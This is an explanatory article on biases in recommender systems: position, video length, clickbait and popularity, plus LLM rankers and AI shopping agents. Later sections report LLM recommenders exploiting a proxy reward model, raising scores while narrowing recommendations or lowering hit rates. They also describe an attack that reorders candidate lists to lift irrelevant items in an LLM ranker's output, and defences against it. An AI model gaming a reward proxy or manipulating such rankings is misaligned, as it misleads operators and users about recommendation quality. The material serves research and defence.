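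The experiment also supports the finding from Expedia that position affects which hotels people open but not which ones they book. Once people had opened a story, they were about equally likely to recommend it wherever it had appeared and whether or not they had seen popularity bars. Hogg and Lerman's participants, however, recommended 66% of the stories they opened when vote counts were displayed and 50% when they were not. The counts may have changed people's opinions, or people may have used them to choose which stories to open.

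### Correcting position in a large shop

These markets were small, and their rankers were cruder than those a large company would use. Dzhoha and colleagues tested the separate position branch on a real platform, Zalando, by adding it to a catalogue ranker that did not correct for position. They trained the model on 250 million shopping sessions from 71 million customers in 25 markets. When ranking, the model used the same default position for every item.

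They expected correcting for position to reduce the concentration of interactions on popular items. They reasoned that popular items usually appear near the top, where people look most, so position adds to a lead the items would have had anyway. Retraining on the resulting data makes the old ranking look closer to people's preferences than it was.

In a test on stored data from the following day, the items in the top six places were 4.3% less popular on average, as measured by recent interactions. Relevance, measured by a version of nDCG that corrects for position, rose by 0.16%, which was not statistically significant. In a live test lasting several weeks, the average popularity of the top six fell by 5.7%. Interactions also spread over more of the catalogue. The number of best-selling items that account for 10% of all interactions grew by 3.1%, and the number that account for 90% grew by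 0.5%. Neither customer engagement nor the financial measures changed significantly.

Dzhoha and colleagues argue that a correction can be worthwhile even when relevance does not measurably improve, because spreading sales more widely is fairer and attracts more sellers. This is plausible, but a few weeks of testing is too short to establish whether more sellers join. Recommending less popular items can also reduce relevance. In the offline test, a random order cut the average popularity of the top six by 48% but lowered relevance by 27%. Giving the position branch more influence than it had in the chosen version reduced popularity by up to 15% but lowered relevance by 2.7%, probably because it removed some genuine appeal along with the position effect.

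Several differences could explain why the live test showed no gain in engagement, even though the wrong order reduced clicks by 15% in the lock-in example. A and B were chosen to satisfy the condition, and most pairs in a shop may not satisfy it. A ranker that uses a customer's history also has much more information than click counts alone. The correction may also have been incomplete, and the live test compared two models rather than following each through many rounds of retraining. After the launch, the skew in popularity across the catalogue fell by 2.5%, though the researchers caution that traffic and stock changed over the same period.

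### Showing uncertain items on purpose

Exploration means giving some items more exposure than the current ranking would, to learn how good they are. In the example, B never appears at rank 1, so the ranker gets no data on how it would perform there. If the system puts B first for 100 users, B gets about 50 clicks, give or take 5, where A would have got about 30, and that difference is large enough to correct the order.

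Here the experiment gains clicks, since B first is the better order. It loses clicks when the ranking was already right. If B is on top and the system still puts A first for 5% of users, it loses about 5 clicks per 1,000 displays, or just under 1%. The random swaps on Amazon Music's home page also caused this kind of loss.

Exploration takes many more impressions when clicks are rare. Suppose A's relevance is 2.5% and B's is 3%. The system would need to show B at rank 1 about 4,700 times before the expected difference reached twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Few companies could show every item in a large catalogue that often at rank 1, so they have to choose which items to explore.

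*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* proposes the mildest option, which is to randomly flip pairs of neighbouring results so that each result in a pair is the lower one half the time. In second place, B gets 250 clicks per 1,000 displays and A gets 150, so B is judged the better result. The paper proves that, with enough such data, a learning algorithm settles on the correct order, assuming that a perfect ranking exists and no two documents are equally relevant. An earlier method without flips treated a click as a preference for that result over the unclicked ones above it. All its evidence therefore contradicted the displayed order, and it tended to learn the reverse.

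Swaps have to connect the parts of the list that the designer wants to compare. In an example from *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022), two items trade places at ranks 1 and 2, and two others trade places at ranks 3 and 4. If the propensity of rank 1 is taken as 1, the click rates show that the top pair have relevances of 0.9 and 0.8, and that one of the lower items is twice as relevant as the other. But the better of the lower pair could have a relevance anywhere from 0.4 to 1, so it might be the best of the four or much worse than the top two. Even an unlimited number of clicks on these two rankings would not determine its relevance. The designer could determine it by showing either of the lower items at rank 1 or 2 in one more ranking and collecting enough clicks there.

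A more selective way to explore is to rank each item by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. An unfamiliar item can then appear near the top, but it stays there only if people respond to it. Tennenholtz and colleagues use a version of this method and measure its performance by regret, the total value that users lose compared with the best possible ranker. If a ranker is stuck on the wrong order, regret grows in proportion to the number of users, T. With their method, under certain conditions, regret grows roughly with the square root of T, so serving four times as many users only about doubles the total loss, and the average loss per user falls.

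Exploration works against position bias because the system can change an item's position. It has less control over popularity. If people prefer items that they know to be popular, an item's past success keeps raising its clicks wherever it appears. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that no ranker can solve some problems of this kind. For example, a good item and a worse one can get exactly the same clicks from then on if popularity has a stronger effect on the worse item. Their method avoids this only if the effect of popularity varies enough among users, independently of quality. In their simulations, a ranker that explored but ignored the effect of popularity on users did much worse than one that allowed for it. A platform could weaken the effect by hiding its view and like counts, though people may still hear elsewhere that an item is popular.

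## Which other signals stand in for interest?

Like position, a video's length, title and popularity affect how much people click and watch, so a model trained on clicks or viewing time can use any of them in place of relevance. A system can correct for position by moving items around, but a video's length and title stay the same wherever it appears.

### Watch time and video length

Short-video platforms rely on watch time because every view produces some, while likes and comments are rare. But a longer video gives people more seconds to watch. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) found that watch time rose with video length in more than 20 billion records from Kuaishou. Over 11 months, the app also showed longer videos increasingly often. They attribute the shift to the platform's goal of increasing watch time,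 although creators may also have been uploading longer videos.

Dividing watch time by video length creates the opposite problem. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting completion ratio can favour short videos. Suppose somebody watches 12 seconds of a 15-second clip and 60 seconds of a three-minute video. The longer video has more watch time and the clip has a higher completion ratio (80% against 33%), but neither measure establishes which one the person preferred.

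Zhan and colleagues instead compare each view with other views of videos of similar length. Their method sorts logged views by video length and divides them into equal groups. Within each group, it replaces every watch time with its quantile, the share of the group's views that lasted that long or less. A single model learns to predict this quantile from the user and the video. To rank new videos, the method converts each predicted quantile back into seconds, using the watch times in that video's group.

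Suppose there are two groups with ten past views each:

| Video length | Watch times in seconds |
|---|---|
| 10–20 seconds | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 18 |
| 60–120 seconds | 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 45, 60, 80, 110 |

Suppose a user watches 14 seconds of a short video and 20 seconds of a long one. Of ten views of short videos, eight lasted 14 seconds or less, so her quantile for the short video is 0.8. Of ten views of long videos, five lasted 20 seconds or less, so her quantile for the long video is 0.5. The short video did better for its length, even though she watched the long one for more seconds.

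However, the last step converts the predictions back into seconds. If the model predicts 0.8 for the short video and 0.5 for the long one, the conversion gives 14 and 20 seconds, and the long video ranks first. Zhan and colleagues intend this, because they want to remove the effect of length on which videos get shown but regard the extra seconds people spend on long videos as real. Their method therefore predicts watch time more accurately, but a platform that ranks by seconds can still favour long videos.

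In a 24-hour live test on Kuaishou, the method increased total watch time by 0.746% compared with a model that directly predicted the seconds watched. Each version served 5% of users. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so the test provides no evidence that people enjoyed the videos more.

*Alleviating Video-Length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation* (2023) trains a model on pairs of videos of similar length, so that the model can't rely on length to predict which one a user preferred. On a measure of viewing time, the model beat the best existing method by 1.81% on Kuaishou data and 11.32% on WeChat data.

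Kuaishou's generative recommender goes further and trains on the quantile itself. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), it compares how long a user plays a video with how long she played past videos of similar length, which also adjusts for people who finish nearly everything. Views in the top quarter count as positive, videos the user marks as disliked count as negative, and the rest are not used for training. In the example above, the short video would have the advantage.

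In the first live test, which used training data from the older recommendation pipeline, watch time on the main app rose by 1.054%, but people viewed 0.901% fewer videos and wrote 4.982% fewer comments. When the engineers added views of the new system's own recommendations to the training data, watch time rose by 0.648%, videos viewed by 0.716% and comments by 6.392%. Both versions used the same length correction, so the source of the training data made a large difference.

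Comparing videos of similar length still leaves the problem that watch time stops when the video ends. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) found that among videos people had played to the end, the shorter ones less often received explicit feedback. Finishing a ten-second clip is weak evidence of interest, yet it ranks near the top of its group. The paper proposes estimating how long the person would have watched if the video had not ended. This can't be observed, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

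The most personalised versions also have little data to learn from. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) warns that some methods estimate a range of watch times for each user and video from a single view, which can make the estimates unstable.

Video length does not account for all the errors in watch-time prediction. *DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a predictor that was accurate on average but overestimated short views and underestimated long ones, and did so in every quartile of video length. Some of this error is unavoidable, since no model can foresee every unusually long view. *DADF* adds a second model that multiplies the first one's prediction by a correction factor. In three live tests at Kuaishou, time spent per device rose by 0.199% to 0.649%. The correction is meant to improve watch-time predictions, and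 Yang and colleagues do not present it as a measure of interest.

### Autoplay and other defaults

In a full-screen feed, videos start automatically and people have to act to stop them, whereas on a page of links they have to choose a video before they can watch it. Chang and colleagues note that a long view in a full-screen feed can come from enjoyment or from passive watching. A short view can mean that the user disliked the video, got what she wanted quickly or was looking for something else. A model trained on watch time will therefore favour both the videos people enjoy and those they don't bother to skip. Other defaults cause the same problem. For example, someone who lets the next episode play has done nothing to show that she wants it.

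For YouTube Shorts, Chang and colleagues built a two-part model. The first part predicts watching, liking and other responses from only the video's length, the session and how readily the user tends to respond. The second has access to all the features but is trained to predict only what the first part misses. It summarises each view with three numbers that represent how much the user watched, how actively she responded and whether her response was positive or negative.

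The third number separates views that have the same watch time. Three people may watch a video to the end, after which one scrolls on, one likes it, and one presses dislike. The ranking score uses the amount watched and the direction of the response, but not how active the response was, because pressing dislike is active too.

In a 14-day live test, YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67% without harming the other measures the team monitored. Chang and colleagues do not define the enjoyment measure, and the test replaced the whole scoring model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of passive watching. On stored data, the new model predicted likes and dislikes better than the old one. It predicted completion better for videos over a minute long and worse for shorter ones. Chang and colleagues think the old model did well on short videos by relying on their higher completion rates.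 That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the new model were simply worse at judging short videos. A more direct test would be to switch autoplay off for a random group of users and compare which videos lose the most viewing.

### Clickbait, thumbnails and size

People decide whether to click before they have seen the content. The survey *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) separates an item's exposure features, such as its title, from its content features, such as the video itself. It defines clickbait bias as recommending too many items with attractive exposure features but poor content.

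Suppose 1,000 people look at each of two videos. The first has a sensational title, and 300 people click, but only 60 are glad they did. The second has a plain title, and 200 people click, of whom 160 are glad. A ranker trained on clicks ranks the first video higher. Correcting for position doesn't help, because people who look at the first video are more likely to click on it, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.2.

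*Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang and Feng, 2020) proposes a correction that estimates how likely the user would be to click if the item had only its title and cover, and reduces the item's score accordingly. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the sensational video scores 0.30 overall and 0.25 on title and cover alone, leaving 0.05. The plain one scores 0.20 and 0.08, leaving 0.12, so it now ranks first. On real-world datasets, the method significantly improved people's satisfaction after clicking. One risk is that too strong a correction would penalise items for having good, accurate titles.

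Rewarding time spent after the click would also rank the sensational video lower if disappointed people leave quickly, but it would favor long videos again.

Thumbnails present the same difficulty as titles. Wang and Feng treat the thumbnail and the title together, so their results do not establish how much the thumbnail contributes. A platform could find out by randomly showing people different thumbnails for the same video, then comparing clicks and what people do after clicking.

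An item's size is more like position, since the platform usually sets it. A large tile at the top of a home page can attract more looks than a small one in the same place, so a correction based only on rank would treat the extra clicks as interest in the item. Prominent neighbours matter too, as the ads and shopping boxes did in the browser-extension experiment on Google. If the platform sometimes varies the size at random, it can estimate an examination propensity for each combination of size and position, as it would for each cell of a grid.

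### Popularity

Popularity partly reflects quality, but also earlier exposure, through the feedback loop described in the previous section. In the MovieLens film dataset, about 20% of the films received about 65% of the ratings, according to Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*. They also found that high ratings are concentrated on popular items. A model trained on such ratings has many more examples of people liking popular items than other items, so it recommends the popular ones too often.

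Mansoury and colleagues replace each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. Five stars then count for less on a film that nearly everyone gives five stars than on one that usually gets three. This resembles the quantile method for watch time. In tests with six recommendation algorithms on four datasets, the method spread exposure more evenly with negligible loss of accuracy. But it needs ratings on a scale, so it can't help a model that learns only from whether people clicked.

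Popular items are also a safe guess for a user the system knows nothing about. That makes popularity an easy shortcut even for a model that has each user's full history. The early Disney+ ranker, for example, recommended the same few titles to nearly every profile.

### A reward that does not depend on the user

In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) traced a shortcut of this kind to one part of a training signal. They started with a small language model trained on people's purchase histories to generate the identifier of the next item. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several candidates, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to generate candidates like those that scored higher.

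The reward came from a second model, a conventional recommender called SASRec, which scored how well each candidate suited the user's history. This score is a collaborative reward because SASRec learned from the histories of many users. SASRec did not change during this training.

The main tests used Amazon data on beauty products (15,750 test users and 7,819 items) and sports products (19,679 test users and 10,052 items). In one version, each item had a Semantic ID, a short code built from its description, so similar items could share parts of their codes. In the other, each item had an Atomic ID, a single unique symbol. The hit rate is the share of test users whose real next item was among the model's top ten.

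On Beauty with Semantic IDs, the number of distinct items that the model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. The hit rate fell only from 0.0851 to 0.0843, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the loss of variety. Across the two datasets and two kinds of identifier, the number of distinct top-ranked items fell by 36% to 80%.

Neither the scoring model nor reinforcement learning in general accounts for the narrowing. SASRec put 3,407 different items first when it ranked the Beauty catalogue directly, and the language model still put 1,313 different items first when Li and colleagues gave it random rewards.

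#### Splitting the reward

Li and colleagues split SASRec's score for user u and item i into two parts:

score(u, i) = m(i) + e(u, i)

The first part, m(i), is the item's average score across many users, estimated from 4,000 purchase histories. The second part, the residual e(u, i), is how far this user's score is above or below that average.

An invented example with two users and three items shows why the average is a problem:

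| | Item P | Item Q | Item R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for user 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Score for user 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Item mean | 7 | 5 | 5 |

A recommender that uses the histories gives Q to user 1 and R to user 2 and earns 8 each time. One that gives P to everybody earns 7 without using any information about either user. Picking at random earns about 5.7, so always choosing P captures more than half of the possible gain over random choice.

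Li and colleagues' training method compares candidates generated for the same user. P scores above the average of the three items for both users, so training makes it more likely for both. Training makes Q more likely for user 1 and less likely for user 2, and these changes partly cancel until the language model has learned to tell the two users apart. This may be why the language model's recommendations narrowed even though SASRec's own rankings did not.

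Subtracting each item's mean removes the advantage. P then scores 0 for both users, Q scores +3 for user 1 and −3 for user 2, and R scores the reverse. Any item given to everyone scores 0 on average, so the recommender can gain only by matching items to users.

#### Training on each part

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues trained the language model on each part of the score separately. They also tried a version that divides the residual by how much the item's scores vary across users, with a lower limit on the divisor. These are the results with Semantic IDs, with each trained version averaged over three runs:

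| Reward | Beauty: distinct first items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: distinct first items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 0.0851 | 840 | 0.0473 |
| Full score | 837 | 0.0843 | 169 | 0.0418 |
| Item mean only | 32 | 0.0318 | 15 | 0.0306 |
| Residual only | 1,830 | 0.0813 | 699 | 0.0433 |
| Residual divided by its variation | 1,915 | 0.0818 | 1,652 | 0.0464 |

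Training on the item mean alone left 32 distinct first items on Beauty, while training on the residual alone left 1,830. Doubling the weight of the mean in the full score cut the number from 837 to 358. Li and colleagues conclude that the item mean contributes to the narrowing but don't claim to have measured how much.

The last two rows of the table are also the two corrections they propose, per-item centering and per-item standardization. Both produced more distinct first items than the full score in every setting, including tests with three other scoring models and two larger language models.

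In one of the four main settings, Beauty with Semantic IDs, centering gave a lower hit rate than the full score in all three runs. Standardization also gave a slightly lower hit rate there, but the difference was not significant in any run. In the other three settings, neither correction lowered the average hit rate. On Sports with Semantic IDs, however, the corrected models still had lower hit rates than the model before reinforcement learning.

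These averages combine gains for some users with losses for others. With Semantic IDs, standardization raised the hit rate from 0.0315 to 0.0401 among Beauty users whose next item was moderately popular, but lowered it from 0.1556 to 0.1416 among those whose next item was very popular. The gain for moderately popular items is better evidence of learning about users than the count of distinct items, because a recommender that chose at random would also put many different items first.

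An item's mean score is related to its popularity but not identical to it. The logarithm of an item's past interaction count accounts for 38% of the variation in mean scores on Beauty and 67% on Sports. Li and colleagues also tried subtracting a popularity penalty from the full score. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, the stronger penalty gave 1,377 distinct first items and a hit rate of 0.0852. A designer who prioritizes accuracy might therefore prefer it in that setting, but in all four settings it gave fewer distinct items than either correction.

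All of these tests used stored purchase histories, so they cannot show whether people would have liked the less popular items, or how the choice of reward would affect later rounds of training data.

### Higher scores without better recommendations

Companies that train generative recommenders on scores from another model have reported similar failures. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, that was trained with a ranker's predicted click rates as the reward. Training on this reward alone raised the average score of the top ten recommendations from 0.1981 to 0.2158, but the hit rate fell from 11.01% to 10.39%, and the share of generated codes that matched no real product rose from 0.08% to 0.89%.

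Adding a fixed amount of ordinary training on people's logged choices raised the score further, to 0.2391, with a hit rate of 11.06%. Although the proxy score had risen by a fifth, this version did not significantly change product page views, click rate or time spent in a live test of about two weeks.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the ranker's training data, which cover only items that the shop had displayed. The ranker can therefore score popular alternatives above a less familiar item that the user chose. Re-sorting 50 candidates by the ranker's score moved the chosen item up by less than half a place on average, but by about 11 places when the generator had put it outside its top third.

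The correction uses the reward only when it is likely to help. For the reward to apply, the generator must have ranked the real choice outside its top third, and the ranker must put that choice in its top third and unrelated items in its bottom tenth. By the end of training, the hit rate was 11.63%. In a one-week live test, page views rose by 0.43%, click rate by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant. The two live tests ran at different times against different controls, so their results can't be used to compare the two versions directly.

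*GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from JD.com, reports a similar problem with a model that scores users' preferences. When that score was the only reward, the best score among 50 candidates rose from 0.1776 to 0.1797, but the hit rate fell from 71.92% to 69.75%. The team then withheld the reward from candidates below a minimum relevance and added training on items that people had clicked or bought. Together, these changes raised the score to 0.1892 and the hit rate to 74.38%. In a month-long live test, the full system got 9.5% more clicks than the old pipeline, while a version without reinforcement learning got 8.5% more.

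Other teams have dropped the separate scoring model. *OneSearch-V2* (2026) argues that such models overfit to a narrow part of the logs, and uses people's behaviour directly instead. *OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Its system at JD.com takes the desired action, such as a click or an order, as an input and learns from whether its suggestions match what users then did. In live tests, the value of goods sold was 2.8% to 6.8% higher than with the previous version, though the new version also changed other parts of the training.

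The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares a scoring model with direct feedback based on playing time in a live test on Kuaishou's main app. Direct feedback increased watch time slightly more, by 0.610% compared with 0.537%. The scoring model, which combined several objectives, increased likes by 6.552%, compared with 2.435% for direct feedback, and comments by 15.472%, compared with 0.944%. Direct feedback avoids the errors of a scoring model, but a recommender trained on playing time can still favour videos that people watch passively.

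## How does list order sway language models that rank or choose?

Some recommenders use a large language model to rank the final candidates. An earlier stage retrieves a few dozen items, and a program puts them in a prompt with the user's history. A model that reads all the candidates together and returns them ranked is called a listwise ranker. AI shopping agents do something similar when they read a page of products and choose one to buy. In both cases, the answer depends partly on candidate order, the sequence in which the items appear in the model's input.

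The order in which candidates are listed can affect a language model's output even if the model has never learned from clicks. This differs from people clicking near the top of a screen, because users may never see the candidate order. The candidates are a set, so their order should not matter unless the system sorts them by retrieval score. In that case, favouring early candidates partly works as a shortcut, but it also repeats the retrieval stage's mistakes.

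### Why the sequence matters

Most language models use causal attention, so they process each token (a word or part of one) using only that token and the ones before it. In a list of candidates, the model processes each candidate using information about earlier candidates but not later ones. The same description therefore gets a different internal representation in each position.

Positional encodings, which tell the model where each token is, add a second effect. With the common kinds, attention between two tokens tends to weaken as the distance between them grows. Du and Liu (2026) built a system that matches résumés to a job posting, and in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* they point out that this decay weakens the link between the posting and the last résumés. If the posting ends at token 600 and each résumé is 500 tokens long, the first résumé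 starts at token 601 and the tenth at token 5,101.

The third cause is token bias, a preference for particular labels. Rankers often answer with a label such as "A" or "1" because repeating a whole description would take too long, and a model may favour some labels because of patterns in the text it was first trained on. Since the first item is usually labelled A, a model that keeps choosing it could be responding to the position, the letter or the item itself. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the labels and the order independently. Du and Liu give résumés random ID numbers during training, so that the model is less likely to learn a preference for any one number.

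These mechanisms can favour different ends of the list. Du and Liu describe earlier experiments in which models chose a relevant item more often when it came early. But Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that a small Llama model with no extra training put later candidates in its top five more often than early ones. Finding out which slots a ranker favours therefore requires testing that particular ranker.

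### Changing nothing but the order

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, measured how far an item can climb when only the order of the input changes. They trained language models to rank 25 candidates based on a user's recent history. The data came from MovieLens and Amazon reviews of books and fashion. For each of 300 candidate lists, they picked one target, a "label-0" item that the user had not interacted with in the later data set aside for testing. Such an item counts as irrelevant in the test, although the user might have liked it.

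They then shuffled the 25 candidates 50 times, ran the ranker on each version, and kept the order that gave the target its best rank. The items, their descriptions and the model stayed the same throughout. Their main measure, promo@5, is the share of all targets that meet two conditions:

- the target's average rank over the 50 orders is outside the top five
- its best rank in any order tried is inside the top five

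A film that ranks ninth on average counts if one list order lifts it to fourth, but a film that averages third doesn't, because it was already in the top five.

For the main model, Llama-3.2-3B, promo@5 on MovieLens was 0.12, and the best order improved a target's rank by 3.3 places on average. To check that this was more than noise, Zhang and colleagues moved a single target through all 25 input positions while keeping the other items in sequence. The target's average output rank varied by 3.1 places. It ranked best when placed a little before the middle, and worse at the very start and towards the end. Moving a target to a favourable position improved its rank by 1.86 places, compared with 0.33 for adding the user's favourite genre to its description, though a more careful rewrite of the description might do better.

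Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in all. Five of them belong to the Qwen3 family and differ mainly in size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their promo@5 scores show no steady fall as the models grow:

| Qwen3 model | MovieLens | Amazon Fashion | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 4 billion | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
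| 8 billion | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Each figure is based on 300 targets, so differences of a few hundredths could be chance. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the table is weak evidence about how the larger ones behave.

The effect of order varies much more between datasets than between models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that order has more influence when item descriptions are less informative, as in the Amazon data. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the models ranked Fashion items least accurately and were still less vulnerable to order there than on Books.

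An attacker would need control over the candidate order, which a seller on an ordinary marketplace doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues instead consider a shared ranking service to which clients send their own lists. But order also matters when nobody is attacking. With a single random order, promo@5 on MovieLens was 0.023, so about one target in 43 reached the top five because of how the list was ordered. The figure rose to 0.067 with five orders and 0.090 with ten, so much of the gain came from the first five orders.

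### Reshuffling as a test

A designer can test for this weakness by shuffling the candidates several times and measuring how well the resulting rankings agree, without picking targets or searching for good orders. Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On MovieLens, the main model had a τ of 0.845, so the rankings from two shuffles agreed on about 92% of pairs. On Books, τ was 0.563, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

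Across the 24 combinations of model and dataset, lower τ went with higher promo@5, with a correlation of −0.97. Some of this is almost built into the measures, since an item whose rank varies a lot will have a better best rank. Much of it also reflects differences between datasets. After adjusting for those, the correlation was −0.78, and among the eight models on MovieLens alone it was −0.54, which is not statistically significant. Reshuffling is therefore a good way to detect a ranker's serious problems with order, but it is less reliable for choosing between similar models.

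Bito and colleagues ran three models on 20 shuffles of each list and recorded how often one item ranked above another, depending on whether each was near the head, middle or tail of the input. For Llama-3.2-3B on MovieLens, the difference between an item's best and worst chance of beating a given rival was 0.48 on average. With 20 shuffles spread over nine combinations of positions, each chance is estimated from about two rankings, so 0.48 is probably too high and is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute estimate.

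They also found that a common check can be misleading. The check asks whether items reach the top five equally often from every input position. But a ranker that sorted items at random would pass it perfectly. These are their results for three corrections, using lists of 25 films and the same Llama model. The hit rate is the share of lists in which a relevant film reached the top five:

| Method | Runs of the model per list | Hit rate | Kendall's τ |
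|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.556 | 0.64 |
| Combine rankings from shuffled orders | 3 | 0.548 | 0.75 |
| Take the top item, remove it, reshuffle, repeat | 25 | 0.563 | 0.83 |
| Adjust for measured position preferences | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.592 | 0.12 |

The last method, adapted from an earlier one called STELLA, had the highest hit rate and made exposure more even across input positions. But its rankings hardly agreed from one shuffle to the next, possibly because it updates its estimates using only the item the model ranks first each time, which reveals little about how to order the other 24. A service that displays five films in no particular order might accept this, but a user who refreshed the page could get a very different list.

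### Defences and their cost

Zhang and colleagues tried five versions of an instruction telling the model to ignore the order, including a list of rules and a request to reason step by step, and promo@5 stayed between 0.120 and 0.130. Their ranker never writes out any reasoning, because it takes its scores from the probabilities it gives to each candidate's text. A model that reasons before answering might still do better.

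Changes to the training or the architecture had more effect. These are the results for the main model on MovieLens, where nDCG covers the top ten places:

| Method | promo@5 | nDCG | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.120 | 0.829 | 1× |
| Training on shuffled lists | 0.117 | 0.849 | 1× |
| Consistency penalty | 0.007 | 0.777 | 1× |
| Order-invariant attention | 0 | 0.784 | 1× |
| Scoring items singly | 0 | 0.763 | 25× |
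| Averaging scores over 20 orders | about 0 | 0.848 | 20× |

Training on shuffled lists made the rankings slightly more accurate but barely reduced the weakness. The training objective may explain this, since it compares only items with different labels. The model incurs no penalty when a new list order changes how it ranks the label-0 items relative to one another, so a target can rise by moving above other label-0 items.

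The consistency penalty directly discourages the model from changing its scores when the list order changes. During training, the model scores the same candidates in two different orders, a formula converts each set of scores into probabilities, and the training loss grows with the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The penalty covers every candidate, whatever its label. The architecture still allows the model to use the order after training, however, and a small effect remained, at 0.007 on MovieLens, 0.067 on Books and 0.047 on Fashion.

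Order-invariant attention uses a mask to limit how the candidates' tokens can attend to one another, and it gives all candidates the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the user's history. Both changes are necessary, since promo@5 was 0.070 with only the mask and 0.090 with only the shared position numbers.

Du and Liu's résumé system combines similar ideas. In its local positional encoding, the tenth résumé in the example above would start at token 601, like the first. The first few tokens of each résumé act as a summary and can draw on the whole prompt, which lets the model compare applicants. The remaining tokens cannot draw on other résumés.

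Invariance lowered nDCG by about 5% on MovieLens, 6% on Fashion and 17% on Books, where it fell from 0.618 to 0.510. The consistency penalty lowered nDCG on Books less, to 0.552. Averaging over many orders seems the best option on MovieLens if 20 times the computing is available. However, Zhang and colleagues inferred its promo@5 from how averaged scores behave and did not run the attack against it.

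A promo@5 of zero means only that list order no longer affects the ranking. When the model scored items one at a time, 15.7% of the label-0 targets still reached the top five, either because the model misjudged their content or because the users might have liked them despite the label.

#### Scoring each item separately

Scoring items one at a time takes a lot of compute if the model has to process the user's whole history again for each candidate. The ranking code that X released in 2026 avoids this with a technique called candidate isolation. The model receives the history and a batch of posts together, but an attention mask lets each post draw only on the history and on itself. The model can therefore score many posts in a single run without any post affecting another's score.

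The MovieLens test with only the mask suggests that, in such designs, a post's place in the batch can still affect its score if the posts have different position numbers, because its distance from the history then varies with its place. Isolation also prevents the model from detecting near-duplicate posts, so a later stage has to handle them.

*Reasoning to Rank* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender from Tencent and Tsinghua University that also judges each item alone, but reasons about it in writing first. The model explains how the item relates to the user's history, a small extra layer converts that reasoning into a score, and the system sorts the items by score. During training, the system instead draws the order at random, one place at a time. The chance that an item takes first place is proportional to the exponential of its score, and each later place is filled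 in the same way from the remaining items. The model then gets a reward equal to the nDCG of the drawn list, so it learns from the quality of whole lists even though it reads only one item at a time. On three Amazon datasets and an advertising dataset, its nDCG was the best or close to the best among the methods tested. The drawback is that the model must write separate reasoning for every candidate.

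### AI shopping agents in 2025

A shopping agent chooses for the user, so when list order sways the agent, it also changes what the user buys. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in August and September 2025. They built a mock online shop called ACES that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot of the shop and a request to buy something that would suit a typical person.

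For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They placed the products at random and also varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges at random, so they could estimate the effect of each separately. In their statistical model, a product's chance of selection is proportional to the exponential of a score that adds up these effects. For eight identical products, the estimates imply the following selection rates, where an even split would be 12.5% each:

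| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 picked the top-left product almost nine times as often as the bottom-right one, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle of the top row. A shop therefore can't assume one slot is best for every agent. Allouah and colleagues also found that moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

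Position still affected the models' choices when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of the same products, so the page layout was not the cause. The pattern did change, however. Claude Sonnet 4 now favoured the first item, with odds of selection 7.5 times those of the last. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first, at 2.9 times the odds of the last, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

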